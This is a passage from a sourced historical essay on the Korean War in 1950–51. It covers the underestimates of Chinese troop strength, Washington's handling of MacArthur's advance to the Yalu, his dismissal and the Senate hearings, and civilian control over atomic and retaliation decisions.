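|---|---|---|
| 15 October | MacArthur: 50,000–60,000 could get across | About 120,000 across, crossing or on their way |
| 2–3 November | Willoughby: 16,500, possibly 34,000 | About 180,000 |
| 6 November | US intelligence agencies: 30,000–40,000 | 180,000 and rising |
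| 11–12 November | Willoughby: up to 76,800; MacArthur's planning staff: 25,500 | Approaching 300,000 |
| 24 November | UN Command: roughly 60,000–70,000 | About 300,000 |

The Army's two official histories disagree about how many Chinese troops crossed into Korea in October. Schnabel puts the number at some 80,000 by 1 November, and Appleman at 180,000. Appleman's figure is probably better, because he lists the armies and divisions that made it up. Schnabel himself gives 300,000 for mid-November.

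Much of the error was due to Chinese skill at concealment. The U.S. Army history describes a march in early 1951 in which a division covered about 18 miles a night for 18 nights. The men walked from seven in the evening until three in the morning and had hidden themselves, their animals and their equipment by half past five. Appleman thinks the first troops to enter Korea moved in much the same way. Pilots flying over them by day saw nothing. The Chinese also disguised the size of their formations. For example, they called an army of three divisions a "unit", and American analysts first took these units for small token forces and later for single divisions.

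Prisoners had described large Chinese forces from the first week, but Willoughby's intelligence staff dismissed the first accounts as "unconfirmed and thereby unaccepted". On 28 October they argued that the best moment for China to intervene had "long since passed", since the North Korean army was nearly finished. They decided what a sensible Chinese government would do and discounted the evidence that it was doing something else. When Almond's chief of staff worried in November about how many Chinese divisions had turned up, Willoughby suggested that only parts of each might be present.

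Willoughby's written reports were more alarming than his conversation. He warned on 5 November that the Chinese could launch a large counteroffensive at any time. Over the next two weeks he reported a build-up near the Changjin (Chosin) Reservoir that might cut off X Corps. He also estimated that China had some 415,000 regular troops in Manchuria. Even someone who believed every low estimate of Chinese troops in Korea could have seen that China was able to send several times as many.

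On 9 November, MacArthur told the Joint Chiefs that his aircraft could keep enough reinforcements from crossing the Yalu for him to destroy the Chinese forces already in Korea. Twelve more Chinese divisions entered the country in the first half of that month.

### Letting the offensive go ahead

MacArthur told the Chiefs on 7 November that continued Chinese reinforcement might force him to retreat. He still planned to attack again, partly because he thought he could measure the enemy's strength "only through such an offensive effort". The next day the Chiefs replied that the intervention they had foreseen in September seemed to have happened, and that his objective "may have to be re-examined".

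MacArthur's answer of 9 November had a sound basis in his orders. The September directive had not covered a major Chinese attack on UN troops in the North, but on 10 October the Joint Chiefs had sent him an instruction that did. If China used major units anywhere in Korea without announcing it first, he was to continue as long as he judged that his forces had a reasonable chance of success. This was a conditional delegation, meaning permission given in advance for a commander to take a grave step if a stated event occurs. The event had occurred, and MacArthur judged that he should go on to the Yalu. He called any weakening of the aim "fatal" and compared a halt to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

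The National Security Council met the same day. The Chiefs' paper offered three courses: continue, take up a defensive line short of the border, or withdraw. The Chiefs considered the defensive line feasible and perhaps expedient, but they were willing to leave MacArthur's mission alone until China's aims became clearer. In the meantime, they wanted an urgent effort at a political settlement. Marshall was uneasy about how thinly X Corps was spread. Bradley replied that MacArthur had to spread out to occupy the whole country. When Acheson pressed him about a better line, Bradley conceded that one farther south would be easier to hold, but he thought moving back would damage UN prestige and the South Koreans' will to fight. Acheson suggested a buffer zone ten miles deep on each side of the Yalu. The meeting ended with MacArthur's orders unchanged.

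The Chinese had meanwhile broken off contact, and the alarm faded as the front stayed quiet. MacArthur had intended to attack around 15 November, but Walker was so short of supplies that the offensive was postponed to the 24th, which gave Washington another nine days. On 16 November, Truman (1950) assured China in a statement to reporters that UN policy was to hold the Chinese frontier inviolate. Other governments sent warnings, collected in Korean War Online's *The Threshold of Victory*. Australia urged military caution. Sweden's ambassador in Peking reported large troop movements towards Korea. The Netherlands passed on information from Peking that China feared an attack on Manchuria, and believed that China would not intervene further if UN forces stopped fifty miles short of the Yalu.

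Some of MacArthur's subordinates were also worried. His planners warned on 12 November that the 1st Marine Division would expose its flank and rear if it pushed north of the reservoir well ahead of the Eighth Army, but they recommended no immediate change. The division's commander, General Oliver Smith, deliberately slowed down, built an airfield and kept his units together. He wrote to the head of the Marine Corps that the nearest Eighth Army unit was eighty miles away.

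Marshall, Acheson, Lovett and the Joint Chiefs met at the Pentagon on 21 November and generally agreed that the attack should proceed, according to notes in the State Department's *Situation in Korea* (1950). Lovett said they had heard nothing from MacArthur to suggest he could not accomplish his mission. Marshall was glad that Acheson wanted MacArthur to push forward, and thought political proposals should wait until MacArthur had succeeded. The Chiefs agreed that, after a victory, the high ground behind the Yalu would be a better place to stand than the river itself, and Collins traced a line ten to twenty-five miles back from it. The group briefly discussed what would happen if the offensive bogged down, but reached no consensus. Admiral Sherman thought Washington would probably have to tell the Chinese to quit or be hit in Manchuria. American troops reached the Yalu at Hyesanjin that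 day, and the notes record no objection to their being there.

Collins sent MacArthur a proposal for a line on the high ground on 24 November, the day the offensive started. He promised that nothing would happen until MacArthur had given his views and Truman had decided. The plan assumed that MacArthur would first advance to or near the Yalu. MacArthur turned it down on the 25th. He had just flown along the river and was certain that no line south of it would do. He thought Koreans would see a halt as betrayal and other Asians would see it as weakness. He said that once he held the river, he would hand it over to the South Koreans and send the Americans back to Japan.

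Soon after dark on 25 November, Chinese armies hit the centre and right of Walker's line. The next day Willoughby, still confident, predicted that the enemy might "find sanctuary behind the Yalu River" if they kept withdrawing, according to Korean War Online's *Facing New Dilemmas*. On 27 November General Bolte, who had opposed any buffer zone, was still urging the Joint Chiefs to reaffirm their approval of an advance to the border.

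### Weighing the explanations

Lack of time explains very little.

| MacArthur's action | When Washington learned | What Washington did |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October: opens the ground to within 40 miles of Manchuria to all troops | Unclear | No known objection |
| 24 October: sends all forces to the border | Same day | Chiefs query it the same day, then let it stand after his reply of the 25th |
| 5–6 November: orders the bridges bombed | About 3½ hours before take-off | Halts the raid after about 2 hours 10 minutes; allows it later the same day |
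| 9 November: refuses to reconsider his mission | Same day, with 15 days left before the attack | Council meets that day and leaves his orders alone |
| 18 November: announces the attack for the 24th | Six days ahead | Meets on the 21st; sends a suggestion on the 24th |

Only the bridge raid required a quick decision, and Washington acted in time. It had more than two weeks to halt the offensive, but officials spent them waiting for China's intentions to become clear and for MacArthur to win, so the suggestion of 24 November came too late.

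Ambiguous orders explain the events of 24 October well, because the phrase "as a matter of policy" and Marshall's message gave MacArthur grounds for argument. They do not explain the bridges episode, since he understood the halt order and obeyed it. In November, the problem was that the instruction of 10 October, though clear enough, made the decision to continue depend on the judgement of the officer most committed to continuing.

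In all three episodes, Washington deferred to MacArthur because of his success at Inchon. The deference shows in the politeness of the Chiefs' query and in Truman's reason for letting the bombers go. The clearest example came in November, when Bolte advised leaving the orders alone until MacArthur himself reported that he could not continue. But Washington stepped in within hours when bombs might fall on China. In mid-November, Marshall, Acheson and Truman were also ready to let pilots chase Chinese aircraft a few miles into Manchuria, but dropped the idea because every ally they consulted opposed it. Washington was much more reluctant to interfere with ground operations inside Korea, although an army marching to the Yalu probably alarmed China more than a raid on a bridge. It was also easier to refuse a new permission than to cancel one that MacArthur was already using.

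Washington's dependence on intelligence from MacArthur's command matters most in explaining why it did not stop the November offensive. The Army in Washington accepted nearly the same estimates of Chinese strength as MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo, and both relied on the same prisoners and patrols. But Washington also had its own sources. On 2 November, the American consul general in Hong Kong reported that China had formally decided to enter the war. On 6 November, US intelligence agencies warned that each side might keep adding forces until the situation got "out of control". Appleman argues that the President, his advisers and the Central Intelligence Agency were responsible for judging whether China would go to war, and that none of them reached a firm view different from MacArthur's. They made the same mistake he did, even if his reports encouraged it.

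Domestic politics is the hardest explanation to test. Congressional elections were on 7 November, the day after Truman gave way over the bridges, and it would have been awkward to overrule a popular general who had just written that delay would cost American lives. But Truman's stated reason for giving way was military. The two November meetings came after the elections, and the surviving accounts record officials discussing allies, Europe and prestige, but never voters. Politicians rarely let electoral motives into the minutes, so this is only weak evidence that the officials had none.

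### Did MacArthur exceed his instructions?

MacArthur's defenders can fairly say that he largely acted within his instructions in November. The bridges were in Korea, and on 1 November the Chiefs had rejected further limits on air operations near the border. When they told him to stop the raid, he stopped it. The final offensive followed the instruction of 10 October, and Acheson, Marshall and the Chiefs knew its date and let it proceed.

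MacArthur's order of 24 October is harder to defend. Collins cited it in 1951 as a violation of orders. MacArthur set aside a stated policy without asking, nine days after telling the President that South Koreans would hold the border. But the Chiefs learned of the order at once, and by leaving it in force when they could have reversed it, they came close to approving it.

MacArthur is open to more serious criticism for his reporting than for disobedience. The Joint Chiefs had left it to him to judge whether he could continue the advance, and in five days he gave them three very different accounts of the enemy. On 4 November he advised them to wait for more facts. On 6 November he told them that the Chinese threatened to destroy his command, and on 9 November he promised complete victory if American resolve held.

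## What did MacArthur want in 1951, and why did Truman remove him?

MacArthur wanted to blockade and bomb China and to use Nationalist Chinese troops against it. Truman and the Joint Chiefs would not go that far unless China widened the war first. Truman dismissed MacArthur because he kept airing this disagreement in public after being ordered to stop, and because in March 1951 he spoiled a ceasefire offer that Truman was about to make.

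### The four measures

By the end of December 1950, Chinese armies had driven the UN forces out of North Korea. On 29 December the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur that Korea was "not the place to fight a major war". They instructed him to fall back from one position to the next, put the safety of his troops first, and advise the Chiefs on when to evacuate to Japan. He replied the next day by proposing four measures against China. Schnabel and Watson print his message and the Chiefs' responses.

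| MacArthur's proposal, 30 December | Joint Chiefs' reply, 9 January | Joint Chiefs' memorandum, 12 January |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade China's coast | Only once the front is stable or UN forces have left Korea, and after talks with Britain and the UN | Prepare now; impose on similar conditions |
| Destroy China's war industry from the air and sea | Probably only if China attacks US forces outside Korea | Same condition |
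| Bring Nationalist troops to Korea | Refused: unlikely to be decisive and more useful elsewhere | Omitted |
| Let the Nationalists attack the mainland | No specific answer | Lift the restrictions on them now |

In February MacArthur also told the Army staff that he could not safely attempt major operations in North Korea without authority to strike bases in Manchuria. He did not propose sending American ground troops into China, and in April he told Congress that nobody in his right mind would.

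MacArthur argued that China had concentrated its forces in Korea and Manchuria and left the rest of the country exposed. He said the United States could therefore use a small commitment of resources to "severely cripple and largely neutralize" China's capacity for aggressive war and ease the pressure on his troops.

MacArthur's plan depended on the Soviet Union staying out. Acheson described China as Moscow's most important satellite. MacArthur thought it was an independent power that had allied with Moscow for its own purposes, so an attack on China would not necessarily bring in the Soviet Union. He added that China was already fully committed, so "nothing we can do would further aggravate the situation". He believed Soviet leaders would decide whether to fight mainly by comparing their strength with America's.

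MacArthur was right that China had its own aims, as its later break with Moscow showed. But the Soviet Union might still have fought for an ally it did not control, and it had signed a mutual-assistance treaty with China in 1950. MacArthur's argument about relative strength also weakened his case, because a campaign over China would have used up the air power meant to deter Moscow. And he had been just as confident in October 1950 that China would stay out of the war.

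### The case for keeping the war in Korea

The government's witnesses made their case most fully to the Senate in May and June 1951. Bradley testified that the Soviet Union had 35 divisions in the Far East, some 500,000 men, and about 85 submarines near Korea. These forces could have cut the supply lines to MacArthur's army. Vandenberg said the war in Korea was already using 80 to 85 per cent of the Air Force's tactical capacity, about a quarter of its strategic bombers and a fifth of its air defences. Bombing China as well would have left very little for a war with the Soviet Union.

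American planning put Europe first. MacArthur accepted that Europe needed defending, but "not to the point of accepting defeat everywhere else". He argued that European defences would not be ready for two years, and that troops who had fought in Asia would arrive there experienced. Truman wrote to him on 13 January that the United States had to hold the UN majority together, because it would "desperately need to count on" those countries if the Soviet Union attacked. Until American forces had grown, Truman wanted to be very careful about widening the war, even if a step might be justified in itself and help the campaign in Korea.

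The allies did not want a wider war. A blockade would have hurt British trade through Hong Kong, and the Joint Chiefs thought it needed UN agreement. Acheson told senators that the United States was not seeking such agreement, according to a June 1951 press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. He expected more from tighter trade restrictions than from asking countries to go further militarily than they were willing to go economically. The UN General Assembly had recommended an embargo on strategic goods in May, but Schnabel and Watson see no effect on the war.

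China was also holding back. Its aircraft had so far not attacked front-line troops, the ports that supplied them or the American bases in Japan. MacArthur complained that his enemy had a sanctuary in Manchuria, but he had one too, and his was probably more valuable because his army depended on a few crowded ports and airfields.

The Joint Chiefs' position was closer to MacArthur's than they later made it sound. Admiral Sherman, the Navy chief, wrote early in January that "limited wars tend to become unlimited in character" and that the United States should act alone if the UN would not agree to measures such as a blockade. His paper became the Joint Chiefs' memorandum of 12 January, which adopted one of MacArthur's measures outright and two others conditionally. Collins and Vandenberg took a copy to MacArthur in Tokyo. He therefore had some grounds for telling Congress in April that the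 Joint Chiefs had shared his views.

But the Chiefs had called the memorandum's aims "tentatively agreed", and they wrote it when they expected to lose Korea. Two days earlier they had received a message in which MacArthur called his position "untenable" under the existing restrictions. Marshall later testified that "we were at our lowest point" at about that time. General Ridgway, who had taken over the Eighth Army in December, then stopped the Chinese south of Seoul and pushed them back, and his troops had recaptured the city by 18 March. He did so under the same restrictions and without major reinforcements.

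Ridgway's recovery disproved MacArthur's claim that the army could not hold unless Washington widened the war, but not his complaint that a war confined to Korea would not end in victory. The fighting continued until July 1953. Truman had accepted that the war would not end in victory when he approved a policy, NSC 48/5, on 17 May 1951. Its aims were an armistice and a South Korean border no farther south than the 38th parallel, with unification to be pursued by political means. It also called for plans to attack China if China committed aggression outside Korea.

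### The order on public statements

MacArthur began to criticise government policy on the war publicly only after the Chinese offensive of late November. On 1 December he told a magazine that the ban on attacking Manchuria was "an enormous handicap, without precedent in military history". He also complained of selfish and short-sighted views in Europe when Truman was about to reassure the British prime minister that the United States did not want a war with China.

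Truman's response, dated 5 December, applied to the whole executive branch, though he was plainly aiming at MacArthur. Officials had to clear speeches and press releases on foreign policy with the State Department and those on military policy with the Defense Department. Commanders overseas were to use "extreme caution", clear everything except routine statements and stop communicating directly with newspapers about policy. The Joint Chiefs sent the order to MacArthur and all other major overseas commanders on 6 December for "guidance" and "appropriate action".

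Truman later said he should have relieved MacArthur then, but had not wanted to seem to be punishing him for losing a battle. According to Korean War Online, Truman blamed MacArthur for the way he excused the failure of the November offensive, not for the failure itself.

At first MacArthur complied. He submitted a communiqué on 9 December, and the Joint Chiefs told him to leave policy out of future ones. For the next two months he argued for attacking China only through official channels, as he was entitled to do. But Major General Courtney Whitney, a member of his staff, had advised him that the order covered formal public statements and not communiqués, correspondence or private conversation. On 13 February and 7 March he again criticised the restrictions in public without clearing his remarks. Washington regarded both statements as violations but did nothing about either, which must have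 encouraged him to think the order was loose.

### The parallel becomes a tactical matter

By late February, Ridgway's advance had again raised the question of whether to cross the 38th parallel. On 23 February, Acheson proposed new orders that would bar a major advance across it. He reported that nearly all UN members opposed such an advance, and he feared that some allies might leave the war if the United States went ahead alone. According to *The Crossroads*, another chapter of Schnabel's history on Korean War Online, the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force found his proposal reasonable. The Joint Chiefs objected strongly, arguing that a halt at the line would let the enemy mass safely behind it and that consulting allies would reveal the plan. Marshall sided with them and told Acheson that the proposal should not go to Truman.

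MacArthur was more accommodating than his reputation suggests. On 2 March he drafted a passage for his report to the UN promising not to use his authority to cross the 38th parallel arbitrarily if there were convincing political reasons against it. Officials in Washington asked him to delete the passage because they did not want to draw attention to the parallel.

On 15 March a reporter asked Truman whether UN forces could go beyond the 38th parallel. "That is a tactical matter for the field commander," he replied, according to a Truman Library transcript (1951). "A commander in chief 7,000 miles away does not interfere with field operations." But in November Truman had halted the raid on the Yalu bridges while he was in Missouri, and his Secretary of State had just warned the Pentagon that crossing the parallel could split the alliance. Truman's remark made it very hard to object to whatever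 MacArthur did there next.

Washington was not well informed about operations. On 17 March the Army's operations chief, General Maxwell Taylor, complained that nobody had told him in advance about the offensive then retaking Seoul. MacArthur replied that it was impractical to send him every detail.

Five days later Ridgway asked permission to advance to a line that lay mostly just north of the parallel. MacArthur approved the plan without referring it to Washington, though he told Ridgway not to cross in force without specific authority. The two men settled the final version when MacArthur visited Korea on 3 April. The attack began on the 5th, and MacArthur told the Joint Chiefs about it the same day. That left Washington no time to review the plan, but it had already given up the chance by leaving in place the September directive, which allowed MacArthur to operate north of the parallel.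 The advance was also modest. MacArthur reported that after one further push he would send only patrols beyond his new positions.

### The ceasefire offer

In mid-March, State and Defense Department officials thought the Chinese might now be willing to talk. They drafted a declaration for Truman saying that the UN Command had driven the aggressors back roughly to where they started and was ready to discuss a settlement. If China refused, the fighting would continue. On 20 March the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur that the announcement was coming and asked what freedom of action he needed in the meantime. He asked them to impose no further restrictions. Truman approved a text on 21 March, and the State Department began clearing it with the other governments that had troops in Korea.

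On 24 March MacArthur issued a statement of his own. He said that China lacked the industry for modern war and had shown its "complete inability" to conquer Korea by force. He warned that if the UN gave up its "tolerant effort" to confine the war and attacked China's coast and interior bases, China would risk "imminent military collapse". He also offered to meet the enemy commander in the field. Allied governments asked Washington whether American policy had changed, and Truman dropped his declaration.

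MacArthur later called the statement routine, and he had a partial defence. The Joint Chiefs had not sent him the text of Truman's declaration. He had twice called on the enemy to surrender without anyone objecting, and in September 1950 a senior State Department official had written that a ceasefire "should be a purely military matter" for the UN commander. But this does not explain why, knowing that a presidential peace offer was days away, he published a warning of attacks on China that the President had refused to authorise.

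MacArthur's statement may not have prevented a settlement. China had ignored two other diplomatic approaches that spring, and Schnabel and Watson think Truman's appeal would probably have failed too. But after the statement, Truman could no longer decide whether and how to make the offer. On 30 March the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, wrote that the Chinese were now unlikely to take seriously any statement by the American-led command alone.

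Truman discussed MacArthur's statement with Acheson, Rusk and Lovett on 24 March, the day he heard of it, and all agreed that it broke the December order. The message sent to MacArthur in Tokyo that day contained only a reminder of the order and an instruction to report any enemy request for an armistice to the Joint Chiefs.

### The Martin letter and the decision

The immediate trigger for MacArthur's removal was a letter to Joseph Martin, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, who had asked for his opinion on using Nationalist Chinese troops. MacArthur replied on 20 March that he agreed with Martin, that losing to communism in Asia would make the fall of Europe inevitable, and that "there is no substitute for victory". He did not mark the letter confidential, and Martin read it aloud in the House on 5 April. MacArthur later testified that he could scarcely remember writing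 it.

In his diary on 6 April, Truman called the letter "rank insubordination" and wrote, "This looks like the last straw." He told reporters on 17 May that he had made up his mind in March, when MacArthur issued his "ultimatum" to the Chinese commander, and that the letter "just added fuel to the fire" (Truman Library, 1951). The diary only partly fits this account. It lists several grievances but not the March statement, and Truman wrote as if he had just concluded that MacArthur must go. He may have decided in March that he wanted a new commander and in April that he could wait no longer.

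According to memoirs published in the 1980s, including Paul Nitze's, Truman also had a secret reason for removing MacArthur. In these accounts, Truman learned in mid-March from intercepted diplomatic messages that MacArthur had told Spanish and Portuguese diplomats in Tokyo that he expected to turn the Korean War into a larger war that would dispose of communist China. Truman could not have cited this publicly without revealing that the United States read other countries' messages.

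Truman met Acheson, Marshall, Bradley and his special assistant, Averell Harriman, on the morning of 6 April and kept his view to himself. Harriman wanted MacArthur out at once. Marshall asked for time and worried about a military spending bill in Congress. Acheson favoured dismissal but warned that it would cause "the biggest fight of your administration", so Truman would need all his military advisers behind him. Bradley's position is less clear. Schnabel and Watson write that he opposed dismissing MacArthur immediately, but Schnabel writes in his own Army history that Bradley thought MacArthur deserved dismissal and wanted to consult Collins first. That afternoon Marshall suggested calling MacArthur home for talks. Acheson thought this would be disastrous, since MacArthur would arrive in Washington still holding all his commands and with his future undecided.

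Truman's diary for 7 April says all four men advised dismissal that morning. Schnabel and Watson say the four advised waiting until Monday, and that Marshall and Bradley still made no recommendation. The second version is more likely, because the Joint Chiefs did not meet to form a view until Sunday, 8 April. They talked for nearly two hours, then went to Marshall's office, where he asked each of them separately for his opinion. All thought that, from a military point of view, MacArthur should go. Bradley reported this to Truman on Monday the 9th, Marshall agreed, and Truman announced his decision.

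Army Secretary Frank Pace, who was visiting Korea, was supposed to deliver the order in person, but a communications failure kept it from reaching him. On the evening of 10 April, Bradley heard that the *Chicago Tribune* had the story, so Truman had the order sent directly to MacArthur and called reporters to the White House for one o'clock in the morning. Tokyo radio broadcast the news before the official message arrived, and MacArthur heard it from his wife, eighteen days after his March statement.

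### Why the charge was not disobedience

Bradley summed up the Joint Chiefs' reasons some weeks later. He wrote that there was "little evidence" that MacArthur had ever failed to carry out a direct order from them, but that when MacArthur disliked the policy or his orders, "he would take his case to the public". The Chiefs had lost so much confidence in him that they withheld contingency orders for retaliation against China. They also feared that if he stayed, many Americans would conclude that civilians no longer controlled the armed forces.

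Elsewhere Bradley said that MacArthur had "stretched but not legally violated" the Joint Chiefs' directives. MacArthur had broken the order of 6 December, but Bradley treated that as the President's order, which the Chiefs had only passed on. This is a fine distinction, and Collins would not have fully accepted Bradley's view, since he called the advance of 24 October a violation. Still, the Chiefs had questioned that advance and then let it go ahead, so they could hardly charge MacArthur with disobedience later.

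Publicly accusing MacArthur of "insubordination" would also have been risky, because it is a military offence and he could have demanded a court-martial, which might have acquitted him. Truman used the word in his diary but not in his announcement, which said that MacArthur was "unable to give his wholehearted support" to American and UN policy.

The evidence Truman released also shows that his case against MacArthur was that the general had publicly challenged a policy. The Truman Library (1951) lists five documents that the White House published to support the dismissal: the December order, the notice of the ceasefire offer, MacArthur's statement of 24 March, the reminder sent to him that day and the letter to Martin. None concerns the conduct of a battle, the march to the Yalu or the advance that had begun on 5 April.

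### The Senate hearings

The Senate's Armed Services and Foreign Relations Committees began a joint inquiry in May under Senator Richard Russell, a Democrat. They called fourteen witnesses, including MacArthur, Marshall, Bradley, the three service chiefs, Acheson and former Defense Secretary Louis Johnson.

Marshall told the senators that theatre commanders had often disagreed with Washington, because they saw one area and one enemy while the President had to weigh the whole world. He said it was new for a commander to be "publicly expressing his displeasure" with his country's foreign policy. Bradley said the Joint Chiefs believed MacArthur's programme would mean fighting "the wrong war, at the wrong place, at the wrong time", and against the wrong enemy. He was talking about a war with China, though people often quote the line as a verdict on the Korean War.

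The committees met behind closed doors and released a censored transcript. The censors cut much of the government's best evidence, including Vandenberg's figures for the Air Force and Bradley's for Soviet strength, because it would have shown Moscow how thinly the United States had spread its forces. The full record became public only in 1973, so in 1951 Americans could read MacArthur's case for attacking China but not the strongest reasons against it. Bradley also declined to describe his conversation with Truman on 6 April, and the committees upheld his refusal.

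The hearings embarrassed the Joint Chiefs too. The Pentagon had announced that Truman acted on the "unanimous recommendations" of his advisers, including the Chiefs, but the Chiefs testified that they had only concurred in his decision. The testimony also showed that they had been timid with MacArthur and had not always kept him informed.

Schnabel writes that the inquiry reached no definite conclusions, but he quotes two findings. One was that the dismissal was within the President's powers but "a shock to the national pride". The other was that MacArthur and the Joint Chiefs had "no serious disagreement" about military strategy in Korea. These findings more probably represent a Republican minority than the committees as a whole, because the only members Schnabel lists are Russell and eight Republicans. Even so, writers often attribute them to the full committees. The second finding is hard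 to reconcile with Bradley's testimony, although the memorandum of 12 January partly supports it.

### What it cost Truman

UN diplomats privately greeted the dismissal with "obvious relief", according to *U.N. Diplomats’ Reaction*, an Associated Press report in Papers Past. The report dated British and French hostility to MacArthur from his rapid advance to the border in November. Truman's opponents accused him of giving in to foreign pressure. Allied governments had complained about MacArthur, but Schnabel found no evidence that any of them asked for his removal.

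Half a million people turned out for MacArthur's parade in San Francisco, and most of the letters to the White House backed him. A Gallup poll found that about two-thirds of Americans supported him. Truman said in May that Acheson had advised caution for purely political reasons and had been right to predict a fuss.

Gallup had Truman's approval below 30 per cent even before he dismissed MacArthur, and at his 15 March press conference he had brushed aside a question about it. His approval was in the mid-20s that spring and fell to 22 per cent in February 1952, the lowest Gallup ever recorded for a president. The stalemated war and a run of corruption stories also hurt him, so the dismissal explains only part of the decline.

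## How did Washington keep the gravest decisions out of the field commander's hands?

Truman's government never gave MacArthur control of atomic bombs. In April 1951 it approved an order for air attacks on Chinese bases, but MacArthur never received the order. Both arrangements were meant for an emergency that might leave no time to ask the President, when a commander must either have permission in advance or wait. Washington tried to prepare a quick response without handing over the decision. Later presidents faced the same problem with far more weapons.

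### The press conference of 30 November 1950

Five days after the Chinese armies struck, Truman told reporters he would take whatever steps the military situation required. One asked whether that included the atomic bomb. "That includes every weapon that we have," he replied. He said use of the bomb had always been under active consideration, though he did not want to see it used. He also said the choice of targets was a matter for the military. According to the Truman Library (1950) transcript, he then added that the field commander "will have charge of the use of the weapons, as he always has".

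Taken literally, Truman's remark meant that MacArthur could decide whether to use the atomic bomb. The White House issued a correction the same day, saying that by law only the President could authorise its use and that Truman had not done so. If he ever did, the field commander would have charge of its "tactical delivery". Truman had probably confused the decision to use a weapon with the task of dropping it. A newspaper report in Papers Past attributes the correction to his senior foreign policy advisers, who feared that people would think the atomic bombing of China was imminent.

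The correction did not reassure the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, who flew to Washington. Truman refused to give Britain a share in the decision, and in their joint statement he said only that he wished to keep Attlee informed.

### Who held the bombs

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, made nuclear weapons and kept them in peacetime. The President could order the Commission to deliver them to the armed forces, according to a White House paper attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*. The Act therefore dealt more directly with possession than with use. NSC 30, a policy paper of September 1948, reserved the decision on use to the President. Civilian custody made that rule easier to enforce because it kept the weapons out of commanders' hands.

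The armed forces wanted custody of the atomic bomb. In a letter quoted by CrimeReads, the Joint Chiefs argued that without it they could promise "neither prompt nor effective employment" of the weapon. Truman turned them down in 1948. According to a custody history posted by the Nautilus Institute (2015), the Defense Department gained full custody of the weapons at its storage sites 14 years after the Army received plutonium for the first atomic test in 1945.

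The Korean War began to weaken civilian custody of atomic weapons. In July 1950 the Joint Chiefs set aside Bradley's suggestion to put atomic weapons at MacArthur's disposal, according to Dingman's *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (1988). Three weeks later they sent ten bombers equipped to carry atomic bombs across the Pacific, and Truman let the military take bombs without their nuclear cores to Guam. MacArthur had no operational control over the aircraft. The cores stayed in the United States, ready to follow on a fast plane, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data. The bombs could not produce a nuclear explosion without the cores, and Truman still had to decide whether to send them.

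### Did MacArthur recommend using the bomb?

MacArthur had talked about atomic weapons since the first weeks of the war. In July 1950 he told Vandenberg that he saw "a unique use" for the bomb in isolating Chinese troops if they entered Korea. But Dingman found that when Collins visited Tokyo in early December, with the UN army in retreat, MacArthur thought the front was stabilizing and advised putting off any atomic decision.

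Within days MacArthur seemed to change his position. On 9 December he asked for a commander's discretion to use atomic weapons. On 24 December he submitted a list of targets that would take 26 bombs, and asked for four more to use against invading forces and four against concentrations of enemy aircraft.

The historian Bruce Cumings treats these messages as a serious bid to use the bomb. MacArthur's 1954 interviews, published after he died in 1964, support that reading. In them he said he would have dropped 30 to 50 atomic bombs across the neck of Manchuria.

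Other historians think MacArthur was planning for an emergency. He called his list "retardation targets", the Air Force's term for targets whose destruction would slow an enemy advance, particularly a Soviet one. His next actions fit this interpretation better. The four measures he proposed against China on 30 December, six days after sending the list, did not include atomic weapons. In late January he refused even to consider a proposal to move atomic weapons forward to cover a retreat from Korea. Dingman's notes suggest that the proposal came from Ridgway.

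MacArthur probably wanted the bombs available that winter but did not recommend dropping them. His later statements are a poor guide. In the interviews he explained how he would have won, and in 1960 he claimed that his headquarters had never discussed atomic bombing, which was untrue. Washington did not grant his request of 9 December. The request was important whatever he intended, because granting it would have transferred the decision to use the bombs from Truman to him.

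### The order of 5 April

By the spring of 1951, the Joint Chiefs feared a large air attack on UN forces from bases in China. According to Korean War Online, the State Department had already wanted the French prime minister, René Pleven, to know that the United States would respond to such an attack by bombing those bases. But MacArthur had no orders to bomb them.

On 5 April the Joint Chiefs approved a draft order that would let MacArthur attack air bases in Manchuria and on the Shantung peninsula after a "major" air attack from outside Korea. Bradley and Sherman discussed it the next day with the British ambassador, Sir Oliver Franks, and Lord Tedder of the British military mission. Bradley showed them a chart of about 800 aircraft on some 90 airfields in North Korea, Manchuria and North China.

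The order delegated authority conditionally, but the Joint Chiefs, not MacArthur, would have judged whether the condition was met. According to Nitze's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1951), Bradley wanted authority to issue the order once the Chiefs had determined that such an attack had taken place. In October 1950, by contrast, the Chiefs had let MacArthur judge whether he could go on fighting after China intervened.

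Truman, Acheson and Marshall approved the draft on 6 or 7 April. Schnabel and Watson record that the Chiefs also had to consult the President before executing the order if time allowed, but could act without him if it did not. Truman had therefore delegated his decision in an emergency to the Joint Chiefs in Washington, not to the commander in Tokyo.

The British still objected. Franks said his ministers would not lightly accept American generals making such a decision for every country in the UN force. He suggested warning China after an attack and before any reply, perhaps with a special UN meeting. Sherman asked whether they could give the warning in advance instead, which would have saved time after an attack.

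Officials disagreed about how much time there would be to consult. At a meeting on 18 April, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum on the Substance of Discussions* (1951), Bradley said Washington could decide within 30 minutes during the day. He thought he could reach the British in 20 minutes and that Franks could get an answer in an hour, at the right time of day. Vandenberg expected a concerted attack to do heavy damage over four to five days. If both men were right, there would usually have been time for a couple of hours' consultation. The case for advance permission was strongest for an attack at night, or when officials could not reach the President.

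The British also pressed for better passive defences, which would have made it safer to wait. Vandenberg replied that dispersing the aircraft, building new airfields and finding more anti-aircraft guns would take four or five months, but he feared an attack within weeks.

### Nine bombs for Guam

On 6 April, Truman called in Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. He described enemy aircraft parked wingtip to wingtip in Manchuria and Soviet submarines gathering at Vladivostok, and said he had decided to send complete atomic weapons across the Pacific. He assured Dean that he was not giving the Air Force permission to drop them, and that he would consult the National Security Council's special committee on atomic energy before giving it. Dean then telephoned Vandenberg to arrange the transfer of nine bombs.

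The situation may have been less urgent than Truman made it sound. Dingman points out that MacArthur's intelligence staff found the enemy build-up ominous but not a sign of immediate attack, and that the Central Intelligence Agency's daily summaries to Truman did not mention it.

The July bombs had lacked their cores, but the Air Force now held everything it needed for a nuclear explosion. Truman could no longer rely on a missing part, so the chain of command mattered more. The bombers belonged to Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range bombing force, not to MacArthur. They were due to go on to Okinawa but received orders to wait on Guam. The officer who was to command any strike stayed at Strategic Air Command's headquarters near Omaha instead of going to Tokyo.

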